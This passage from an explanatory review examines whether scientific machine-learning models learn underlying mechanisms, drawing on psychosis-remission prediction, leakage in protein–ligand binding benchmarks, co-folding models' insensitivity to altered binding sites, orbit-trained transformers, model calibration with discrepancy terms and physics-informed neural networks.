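The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting, which any held-out test would catch. The further drop to 0.54 appeared only when the model was tested on patients from another trial. The 0.60 is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of 400 model settings using the same cross-validation that produced it. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors don't get excited about because they know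 that many promising drugs fail in later phases.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The patients may have differed too much, since 47% of adults in their first episode of illness went into remission, compared with only 24% of older adults. The trials may not have recorded important factors, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of the trial itself, such as how it recruited people. Everyone in a trial shares those details, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn what effect they have.

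Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*: the model had too many useless variables. They pooled 18 trials of two related drugs, then drew training and test patients at random from the whole pool, in the same numbers as in the four-trials-to-one test. Differences between trials could not cause a failure, because both sets drew on all the trials. With 33 variables (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the same kind of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the balanced accuracy fell to 0.54, as low as in the original study.

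Useless variables do so much harm because they can correlate with the outcome by chance. Among 1,200 patients, a column of random numbers will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with remission. Among 184 such columns, the largest correlation will be around 0.08. A real predictor with a correlation of 0.05 is then hard to tell from the noise, and the model gives weight to both.

A combination of five methods, trained on 33 variables from 4,384 patients, reached 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three trials that the researchers had kept out of training entirely. Those three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made prediction easier. The model may also rely on something trivial, such as patients with mild symptoms starting closer to the threshold for remission. Hieronymus and colleagues call their results "far from being clinically useful", but the results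 show that prediction across trials is possible, and that the original failure could have happened even if the trials had been identical.

Other results are mixed. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. Each group's model predicted remission in the other group with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66, and models using only eight or nine variables did nearly as well. Classifiers based on brain scans have done worse. According to *Artificial intelligence approaches for schizophrenia prediction and its biomarkers*, they were right 73% of the time within an institution and 55% of the time at other institutions.

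Coveney and Highfield could fairly claim some support from the argument about useless variables. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 33 variables from 217, so no computer can try them all. Hieronymus and colleagues started from symptoms because earlier research had shown that symptoms matter. That is a modest kind of structural understanding, because it requires knowing which variables to include but not how the illness works.

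Passing an external test doesn't prove that a model has learned the mechanism. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients would probably pass at any other hospital that also sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. External validation exposes a model's dependence on local conditions only if those conditions differ at the new site.

### Near-copies in drug-binding data

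A random split also has a weakness when a dataset contains many similar cases, because some will fall in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then get the test cases right by remembering their near-copies, which is a form of data leakage.

Models that learn the sample rather than the system have been a serious problem in drug design. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to predict how tightly a candidate molecule, called a ligand, will attach. They measure this as pK, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in strength. Teams usually train their models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 proteins with ligands attached, and test them on CASF-2016, a separate benchmark of 285 such pairs.

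Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test pair with every training pair by the protein's shape, the ligand's chemistry and the ligand's position. Across the benchmark and an older version of it, 49% of the test pairs had a close match in the training data, usually with nearly the same binding strength. They then wrote a program that does no learning and simply averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured strengths, competitive with some published neural networks.

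They then removed the close matches from the training data, along with many near-copies within it, and retrained several models. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in pK units before and after this change.

| Method | All of PDBbind | Near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar pairs | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five pairs with the most similar ligands | 1.54 | 1.71 |
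| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own network | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS with the protein deleted from the input | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Retrained on the full database, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any published model on this benchmark. Its error of 1.05 units means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of 11, or by a factor of 30 without the near-copies.

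The last row shows how GEMS did without information about the protein. How tightly a ligand binds depends on both the ligand and the protein, so a model that has learned about binding should do badly without the protein. Trained on the full database, GEMS still did better without the protein than the look-up program did with it. Trained on the filtered data, it did worse, but its error of 1.57 was not far above Pafnucy's 1.48 with the protein included. So part of what such models learn still concerns the ligand alone.

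These drops may be larger than they would be on a neutral test, because the filter removed a similar training pair only if its binding strength was also close to that of the test pair. Near-copies with very different strengths stayed in, and these mislead any method that relies on similarity. However, large drops also occur with a different filter. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) divided the database by the similarity of the proteins and ligands. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), several published models lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on that division.

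GEMS's score may also overstate how well the model generalizes. Its first version did much worse on the filtered data, and the researchers reached 1.31 only after substantial redesign. If designers judge each new version by its test score, information about the test cases leaks into the model through their choices. The researchers also got competitive results on a separate benchmark, which makes this less of a worry.

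Removing near-copies from the training data can improve the model as well as the test. In CASF-2016, 144 pairs had no close relatives in the training data even before filtering. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 when trained on the full set and 1.37 when trained on the smaller, filtered one. More cases of the same kind add little to a survey, and here they did some harm. Graber and colleagues think clusters of similar examples encourage a model to memorise.

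A chemist might object that the filtered test is too strict. Much drug design consists of making small changes to known molecules that bind to known proteins, so close relatives are available, and a test that includes them fairly measures how well a model will do that work. The score is misleading only when someone uses it to argue that the model will work on a new kind of protein, which many published scores seemed to show.

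Leakage in individual studies can carry over into reviews that pool their results. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) make this criticism in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, about a review that found brain scans better than clinical records at predicting who would recover from depression.

### Destroying the binding site

Deleting the protein is a crude change to the input. A more informative change alters only the part of the input that should determine the answer. If the prediction should change according to chemistry but doesn't, the model must be relying on something else.

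Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand attached to it. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. On a standard test, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of two hydrogen atoms) of the right position, compared with 38% for the previous best model. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) had learned the forces that hold a ligand in place.

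Their main example was a human protein called CDK2, which holds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help to hold it. The researchers changed every amino acid that touches ATP, in three ways:

- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that had held the ligand.
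- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and uncharged, so that 11 rings filled the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and charge.

All four models had put ATP in roughly the right place in the natural protein. With glycine, all four left it there. With phenylalanine, some models moved it, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept it entirely inside the pocket. Some of these predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. ATP also stayed in the original site after the third change.

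The models had been trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they could have memorized that structure. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a structure outside the training data, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor attached. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the natural version wrong. The other three models got it right and made almost the same prediction after every change.

To check whether these two proteins were unusual, Masters and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on all 285 pairs in CASF-2016. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the natural proteins. After the researchers disrupted the binding sites, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the damage in many cases, but it failed to do so in more than half of those it had first got right, and a user could not have identified these failures from the confidence score.

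Changing the ligand gave more varied results. Glucose sits in its binding pocket partly because its hydroxyl groups form hydrogen bonds with the protein. The researchers blocked these groups one at a time by adding methyl groups, which also made the molecule bulkier. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket after the last addition.

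Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the researchers judged the predictions by chemical reasoning, which is stronger for some changes than for others. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, and a pocket lined with glycine still has room for it, so the old position isn't an absurd guess. Leaving ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine is much harder to defend.

This failure arises because natural proteins with similar sequences usually bind similar ligands in the same place, and almost none lose their whole binding site at once. A model that recognises the family and ignores the details will therefore usually be right about natural proteins. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular mutation will stop a drug from binding, which depends on those details.

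The four models date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to their successors. But *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, published in June 2026, reports the same kind of insensitivity in protein structure predictions, along with failures of the confidence scores.

Models that fail on details can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that, in tests on known structures, the earlier AlphaFold 2's predicted structures seemed worse than experimental ones for working out how ligands bind. But when researchers used both to search for new ligands, they found about as many with either, and of similar quality.

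### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

Altered inputs show what a model ignores. To find out what it has learned instead, researchers can give it a new task that would be easy for anything that had learned the mechanism. Planetary orbits suit this well, because physicists know the mechanism exactly. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

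F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to tides and falling apples, about which the ellipses tell us nothing.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. This gave 20 billion tokens, the units of data the network processes. They then used these to train a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each next position.

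The model was an excellent predictor. On new solar systems, its R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) was above 0.9999. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer, training it a little further to predict the force on a planet. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points, but the predictions for the other points were poor. They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a search program to find the formula that best matched the transformer's predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

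A search program returns formulas like these when the predictions follow no simple law, so treating them as laws that the transformer had learned would be a mistake. The value of cos(cos(2.19m₁)) varies by less than a factor of two across all masses, while the planets' masses in the simulation varied by a factor of 10,000.

A light planet follows the same orbit as a heavier one, so its positions don't reveal its mass. Because the force depends on the mass, the task might have been impossible, and Vafa and colleagues addressed this in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces for every orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better. Finally, they gave the true masses, distances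 and velocities, instead of the orbit, to a very simple method that predicted each force by averaging the two most similar training examples. The search program recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient for a method that already had the right quantities.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a model might have learned the mechanism in a form that makes force hard to extract. Vafa and colleagues therefore built a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It relies on the no-free-lunch result that any method must be biased toward some explanations over others when data are scarce. A model that has learned a mechanism should be biased toward explanations that fit it, and this bias should show in what the model does with a very small dataset.

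The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a state, meaning the set of quantities that determine what the system does next. For orbits, these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
2. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For orbits they made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and each answer was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
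3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each task and record its predictions for the same set of new inputs.
4. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the similarity of the predictions is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²],

where m is a fine-tuned copy and the average E runs over the tasks. If the model sorts orbits by their state, pairs that are alike for the oracle will be alike for the model too. The orbit transformer did not do this. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

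In a simpler example, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both end on the second square, so any task that depends only on the counter's position must have the same answer after either sequence. One score measures how consistently a model gives the same answer for the same position, and another measures how well it separates different positions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer trained on such sequences always predicted a legal next move, yet it scored only 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for separation.

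Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason in the board game Othello. They trained models on the moves of 20 million games, then fine-tuned one to draw the board. The boards it drew often had mistakes, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had originally been trained to predict the next move, and it had apparently learned little more about the board than that task required. Training on a faulty label has a similar effect.

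But the Othello results also show that a model can score low on the probe and still have learned a lot that is useful. The transformer trained on games scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both predicted which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Across five kinds of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but five is a small sample.

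### A different design for the same orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit transformer's failure to its designers' choices, most importantly how they represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had treated coordinates the way language models treat text, as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token.

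A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, here 768, which are random at the start of training. Two neighbouring bins therefore begin as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The network learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict a bin's coordinate from its list of numbers, R² was 0.86. Newton's law requires the distance r, which a network can't calculate well without a good map of space.

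They examined the effect of the bins in a simpler system, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the learned map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error 2.5 times as large, and the team needs 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, extra data helped less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

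The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because the network has to use its own predictions as inputs to predict a long stretch of orbit, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. To correct this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which trains the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

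Even then, the network did not represent forces accurately and had instead learned Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse. Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values gives some quantity. When the network received the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force only roughly (0.9). When it received only the last two positions, the probes scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

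Newton's laws explain why the length of this window matters. For a short time step Δt, they give the next position as approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of gravity. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse by fitting a curve, so a network that sees only two has to work out something equivalent to the gravity term. With a hundred points, it can fit the ellipse and continue it.

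The network with the long window also predicted more accurately, since fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. A team choosing between the two networks by held-out test score would therefore have picked the one that represented force worse.

The study has limits. Every orbit in its main dataset has a sun of the same mass, so two positions are enough to determine the next. In the earlier study the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten, so the network would have needed at least a third position to work out the mass. Linear probes are also weaker evidence than transfer, because they show that one can read a quantity from the network but not that the network would use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network should cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not repeat the force test or the inductive bias probe.

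Both sides of the wider debate can find support here. Plain coordinates and noisy inputs would suit almost any moving object, so the failure doesn't prove that a general method needs physics built in. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws relate a planet's next position to the last two. A designer who didn't know this would have had no obvious reason to choose that window, because it gives less accurate predictions.

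### What the orbit studies imply for general models

The orbit transformers were trained only on orbits. A general language model's training data includes many discussions of Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether such models use the law when it applies. They gave three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The prompt described a planet going round a sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Within one orbit, the force times the square of the distance from the sun is constant, so one known force is enough to calculate all the others. The models' predictions were mostly poor.

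This is weak evidence about current models. It covers five orbits, and the researchers couldn't run the full probe because it requires fine-tuning many copies of a model. The three companies have since released much stronger models. A model that can write and run code could also test an inverse-square formula against the ten known values and immediately confirm that it fits.

The studies show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned a general law, even with 20 billion tokens of clean data. That should worry anyone who takes a scientific model's accuracy as evidence that it has discovered the mechanism. The studies don't rule out that larger or differently designed networks could learn such a law, and the second gives some reason to think that modest design changes can help.

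### Which tests to run, and how to read a failure

A team should first look for near-copies between the training and test cases, because every later score depends on how well the two are separated, and the search needs no new data. At the same time, it can compare the model with a simple look-up program and test the model after deleting a part of the input that ought to matter. The team should then try altered inputs, which takes little more work than running the model again but requires someone who knows the system well enough to say what should change as a result.

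External validation usually costs more because the data must come from other people or places, but teams should still do it if the model will affect patients or anyone else. The new cases should also differ from the old ones in the ways that future cases will. For this reason, forecasters test weather models on storms stronger than any in the training data. Testing transfer to a new task comes last, and many teams can do without it. For example, the maker of a program that predicts how long cement takes to thicken needs to test it on cement from other factories, but doesn't need to test whether it can predict forces, since nobody will use it for that.

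A model can fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to whether it learned the system, so a failure needs a second check.

| Test that failed | Another possible reason | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies removed | The model had less training data | Remove the same number of cases at random and compare |
| Altered inputs | The expected answer was wrong | Do the experiment, or use changes whose effect is already known |
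| External validation | The model was weak to begin with | Pool the old and new data, split them at random and keep the sample sizes the same |
| New task | The inputs don't determine the answer, or there were too few examples | Give a simple method the true state and the same examples |

Hieronymus and colleagues applied the third check to the schizophrenia trials, and the fourth is the oracle in the orbit study. The check on the schizophrenia trials suggested that a shorter list of variables might be enough, although psychiatrists had reason to think the problem was that the trials were too different from one another.

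If a model fails only on kinds of cases missing from its training data, as the pendulum model did, the team should collect those cases. More of the same data is unlikely to help a model that fails despite plenty of varied data, as the orbit transformer did. The team can instead change how the model represents its inputs or build in known physical laws, as *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* does for drug binding.

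## Ways to combine data with mechanistic models

A team can use its knowledge of a system to choose labels, cases and tests for a purely data-driven model. It can also build that knowledge into the model. In their plan for "Big AI", Coveney and Highfield would put conservation laws and symmetries into the design of networks, combine readable equations with flexible learned parts, and tie each parameter to a physical quantity. The available methods differ mainly in how much of the mechanism a team must know beforehand.

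| Method | What the team must already have | What it gets from training or fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate constants | The whole equation | The values of its constants |
| Learn the discrepancy | A roughly correct model | The constants and a correction to the output |
| Penalise violations | The whole equation | A solution, and sometimes the constants |
| Replace one term | All the other terms | The missing term |
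| Build in a law | A symmetry or conservation law | Everything else |
| Train on simulations | A trustworthy simulation | A faster substitute for it |
| Propose and check | A simulation good enough to judge candidates | A short list worth simulating |

### Estimating the constants of a known equation

Suppose the pendulum's designer learns some mechanics but keeps the same few hundred timings, all of swings from less than 10 degrees. The equation of motion has one unknown constant, φ = g/L. The designer picks a trial value of φ and solves the equation on a computer for each release angle aᵢ, which gives a predicted period T(aᵢ, φ). The designer then adjusts φ to minimise

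Σ (T(aᵢ, φ) − Tᵢ)²,

where Tᵢ is the measured period. This is ordinary training, except that the family of functions comes from Newton's laws and has a single adjustable number.

The predicted period is 2π/√φ times a factor that depends only on the release angle. The factor is 1.002 at 10 degrees and 1.180 at 90. Estimating φ from the small swings gives about 9.81 per second squared, so 2π/√φ is 2.01 seconds. The equation then correctly predicts a period of 2.01 × 1.180 = 2.37 seconds at 90 degrees, although no swing in the data started above 10 degrees. Even if each stopwatch reading is off by about a tenth of a second, 300 readings give the average period to within 0.006 seconds, and the prediction at 90 degrees is off by about 0.007 seconds.

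Suppose the designer instead uses the simplified equation, with θ in place of sin θ. It fits the same timings equally well, but its factor is 1 at every angle, so it predicts 2.01 seconds at 90 degrees, just as the model with no mechanism did. A wrong mechanism can therefore mislead as badly as having no mechanism, and perhaps worse, because people tend to trust an answer that comes from an equation.

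*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (Tony O'Hagan, 2016) shows how using a slightly wrong equation affects the estimates of its constants. In its example, a simple machine turns effort x into work y. In theory y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true β is 0.65. But friction wastes a larger share of the effort as effort rises, so the real relation is y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted the straight line to simulated measurements.

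| Range of effort measured | β from 91 measurements | β from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the last row, the estimate is 17 standard errors from the true value. More measurements only make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate, much as in Meng's large surveys, though here the error comes from the equation rather than the sample.

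Extrapolation can produce larger errors. O'Hagan also considered an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a plausible two-constant formula to the object's early temperatures. The formula predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the true peak was 12.2 at time 2.2.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to make a model fit. An engineer who will run the machine only between efforts of 2 and 6 can treat β as a tuning parameter and use 0.529 without much harm.

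### Learning the discrepancy

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed adding the equation's error to the model as a second unknown:

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here zᵢ is a measurement, η is the mechanistic model with constants θ, and εᵢ is measurement error. The new term δ, the discrepancy, is the error that remains in the mechanistic model even with the best constants. Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any data are included, the expected value of δ is zero everywhere, and its values at nearby points are likely to be similar. The analyst then estimates θ and δ together.

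This works well for interpolation. On the simple machine, O'Hagan found that predictions within the measured range improved as data accumulated. But the estimate of β remained uncertain however many measurements he added, and it still missed the true value of 0.65. Extra measurements at efforts up to 4 also did not improve the prediction at an effort of 6.

For any θ, the choice δ(x) = (true value at x) − η(x, θ) fits perfectly. An analyst who sets β to 0.5 can make up the difference with δ, and so can one who sets it to 0.6. Unlimited data would determine the sum of the two terms exactly, but not how to divide it between them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the analyst's initial assumptions about δ can therefore affect the estimated constants no matter how much data arrives.

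Far outside the data, the Gaussian process returns to its starting guess of zero, so the prediction comes from the mechanistic model alone. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work. The mechanistic model, a straight line, predicts 13 with the true β of 0.65 and 11.3 with the fitted β of 0.565. Knowing β exactly would therefore make this prediction worse, and to improve it the analyst needs to know about friction.

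Knowing how the model fails does help. O'Hagan built into the Gaussian process the knowledge that the machine's losses are zero at zero effort and increase from there. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that this version estimates β well, but that such detailed knowledge of a model's error is hard to get. A team can also collect a second kind of measurement, or measure under several operating conditions, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends. For the machine, measuring the heat from friction would show how much of the lost work is due to friction.

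A newer approach restricts the discrepancy δ directly. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split δ into the error that remains even with the true constants and the error that comes from using the wrong ones. They prove that the constants become identifiable if the analyst fixes the average of the first error over a chosen region (zero by default). They used the method to predict how the layered mirrors in chip-making machines withstand heat. Its predictions were accurate at temperatures far above those in the data, and much better than those of earlier calibration methods.

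However, the proof replaces one unknown with an assumption, and the answer depends on that assumption. If the analyst of the simple machine assumes that the straight line is right on average for efforts between 0.2 and 1, β is about 0.63. If the assumed range is 0.2 to 4, β is about 0.57. The first estimate is better because friction matters little at low effort, but the analyst has to know this from mechanics. Recent work has thus made the problem easier only for people who can say where their model is nearly right.

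### A hybrid model of blood pressure

Doctors would like to know how stiff a patient's arteries are, but they can't easily measure it directly. They can measure blood pressure and the flow from the heart. The simplest mechanistic model connecting these, the two-element Windkessel model, treats the arteries as an elastic chamber that drains through a narrow outlet:

Q(t) = P(t)/R + C dP(t)/dt,

where Q is the flow from the heart and P the pressure. R is the resistance of the small vessels, and C is the compliance, or how much the arteries expand for a given rise in pressure. Stiff arteries have a low C. Between heartbeats Q is zero, and the pressure falls more slowly the larger R × C is.

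*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) tested what happens when this model is too simple. The researchers generated pressure data from a three-element version, which has an extra resistance, and fitted the two-element version to that data. Without a discrepancy term, the estimates of R and C were wrong and the stated uncertainty was too small. Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy term δ(t) to the pressure gave wider, more realistic uncertainty ranges.

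Wide ranges are of limited use to a doctor, and *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) narrowed them by fitting several people at once. Each person has their own R and C, but the model's error has similar size and smoothness in everyone, so the researchers estimated those two properties from everyone's data together. Compared with separate fits, this reduced the uncertainty by 34% for R and 47% for C. The ranges from the separate fits already contained the true values for everyone, though some were very wide. Fits that ignored the model's error systematically underestimated both constants.

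The researchers could check the answers only because they had simulated the patients. In real patients, the two-element model will have other errors besides the missing resistance. Its errors may also differ more from person to person, and pooling them would then help less.

Hybrids in cancer research have had mixed results. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, that fitted each patient's data with a model of tumour growth and spread. Adding the fitted constants to the usual clinical data greatly improved predictions of survival. In a study of breast cancer treatment, researchers used the activity of more than 700 genes to predict a mechanistic model's errors. The combination was about as accurate as machine learning alone, but it also gave a molecular explanation of how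 patients responded and pointed to genes missing from the mechanistic model.

### Penalising violations of an equation

A physics-informed neural network is a network trained to satisfy an equation approximately. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis introduced the current form in 2019. For the pendulum, the network takes a time t and returns an angle a(t), and training minimises

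Loss = (1/N) Σ [a(tᵢ) − aᵢ]² + (λ/M) Σ [a″(sⱼ) + φ sin a(sⱼ)]².

The first sum compares the network's output with N measured angles aᵢ. In the second sum, a″ is the output's second derivative, which software can calculate exactly. The square bracket is zero wherever the output obeys the equation of motion. The designer picks the M times sⱼ, called collocation points, and needs no measurements there. The weight λ sets how much violations of the equation count. The designer can supply φ or estimate it during training along with the network's weights.

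The equation can make up for scarce data, so the method suits problems where people know the equation but can take measurements in only a few places. Coveney and Highfield cite it as an example of physics improving on purely data-driven models of fluid flow. But the penalty only discourages violations of the equation, so the trained network's predictions may still violate it.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that it can fail on very simple equations. One was the convection equation,

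∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which moves a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. If the wave starts as sin x, the solution is just sin(x − βt). The networks did well at low speeds, but above β = 10 their error was almost 100%. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

The networks were large enough to represent the right answers, so Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that training failed because the penalty made the error hard to minimise. Starting training at a low β and raising it gradually cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100, as did training on one short stretch of time before moving to the next.

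Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, explained some of these failures differently. At β = 50, their network's output was zero nearly everywhere. Zero satisfies the convection equation but doesn't match the starting wave, so the output has to drop from the wave to zero somewhere, and it violates the equation there. Training had made this violation small at the collocation points but left it large between them, so the loss was low even though the solution was wrong.

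They found this by checking the equation at 10,000 random points not used in training, a held-out test they had not seen reported for these networks before. The test worked here because they could evaluate the equation anywhere, so the test points didn't share the gaps in the training points.

A general penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, removed the failure, as expected if overfitting was the cause. Penalising the slope of the violation worked better, because it prevents a violation from being small at one point and large right next to it. The table compares this method with the best earlier network on each of four test equations.

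| Equation | Best earlier error | Points used | Error with slope penalty | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.72% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 2.1% | 10,403 | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 0.81% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 5.5% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 4,396 |

The network failed for a different reason on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixed materials separate. Its errors were high on both the training and test points, so it wasn't overfitting. Using 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones removed most of the error. The 2021 account was partly right, since some equations are hard to train on.

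Rapidly varying solutions remain difficult. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, modelled ultrasound at 475 kilohertz in molten metal, where the waves are only about 3 millimetres long. They added 136 values from a conventional simulation to the training data. Five established network designs still failed, even with 64-bit numbers and a better training algorithm, although individual runs occasionally came closer. A shallow network made of polynomials reduced the error to about 1%. For the faster vibrations of a beam, that design worked only with both 64-bit numbers and the better algorithm. By late 2026, researchers could avoid the failures on the original test equations, but a team with a new equation still couldn't assume training would work.

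A more basic danger is that the equation itself contains a mistake. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, deliberately gave networks the wrong coefficient. In one test, the networks simulated fluid in a box with a sliding lid, using coefficients that were off by 5% to 100%. The resulting flows differed from the correct network's by 26% to 71%. The training loss did not reveal the error, since it was between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct network. The loss measures how well a network satisfies the equation it was given, whether or not that equation describes the fluid.

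McShannon and Dietrich show how to recover the coefficient from the finished network. If the violation has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, the value that fits the network's output best is

ν̂ = Σ AB / Σ B²,

summed over many points. For the pendulum, A is a″ and B is −sin a, which gives an estimate of φ. On a standard fluid equation, this test wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every coefficient that was off by 2% or more. It tells a team whether the network's coefficient matches the one in its records. If the records are wrong too, the test will find nothing amiss.

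### Replacing only the unknown term

Sometimes a team knows most of an equation but not all of it. A real pendulum loses energy to the air and to its pivot, and the designer may have no formula for that. The designer can keep the gravity term and let a network n stand for the rest:

a″ = −φ sin a + n(a, a′),

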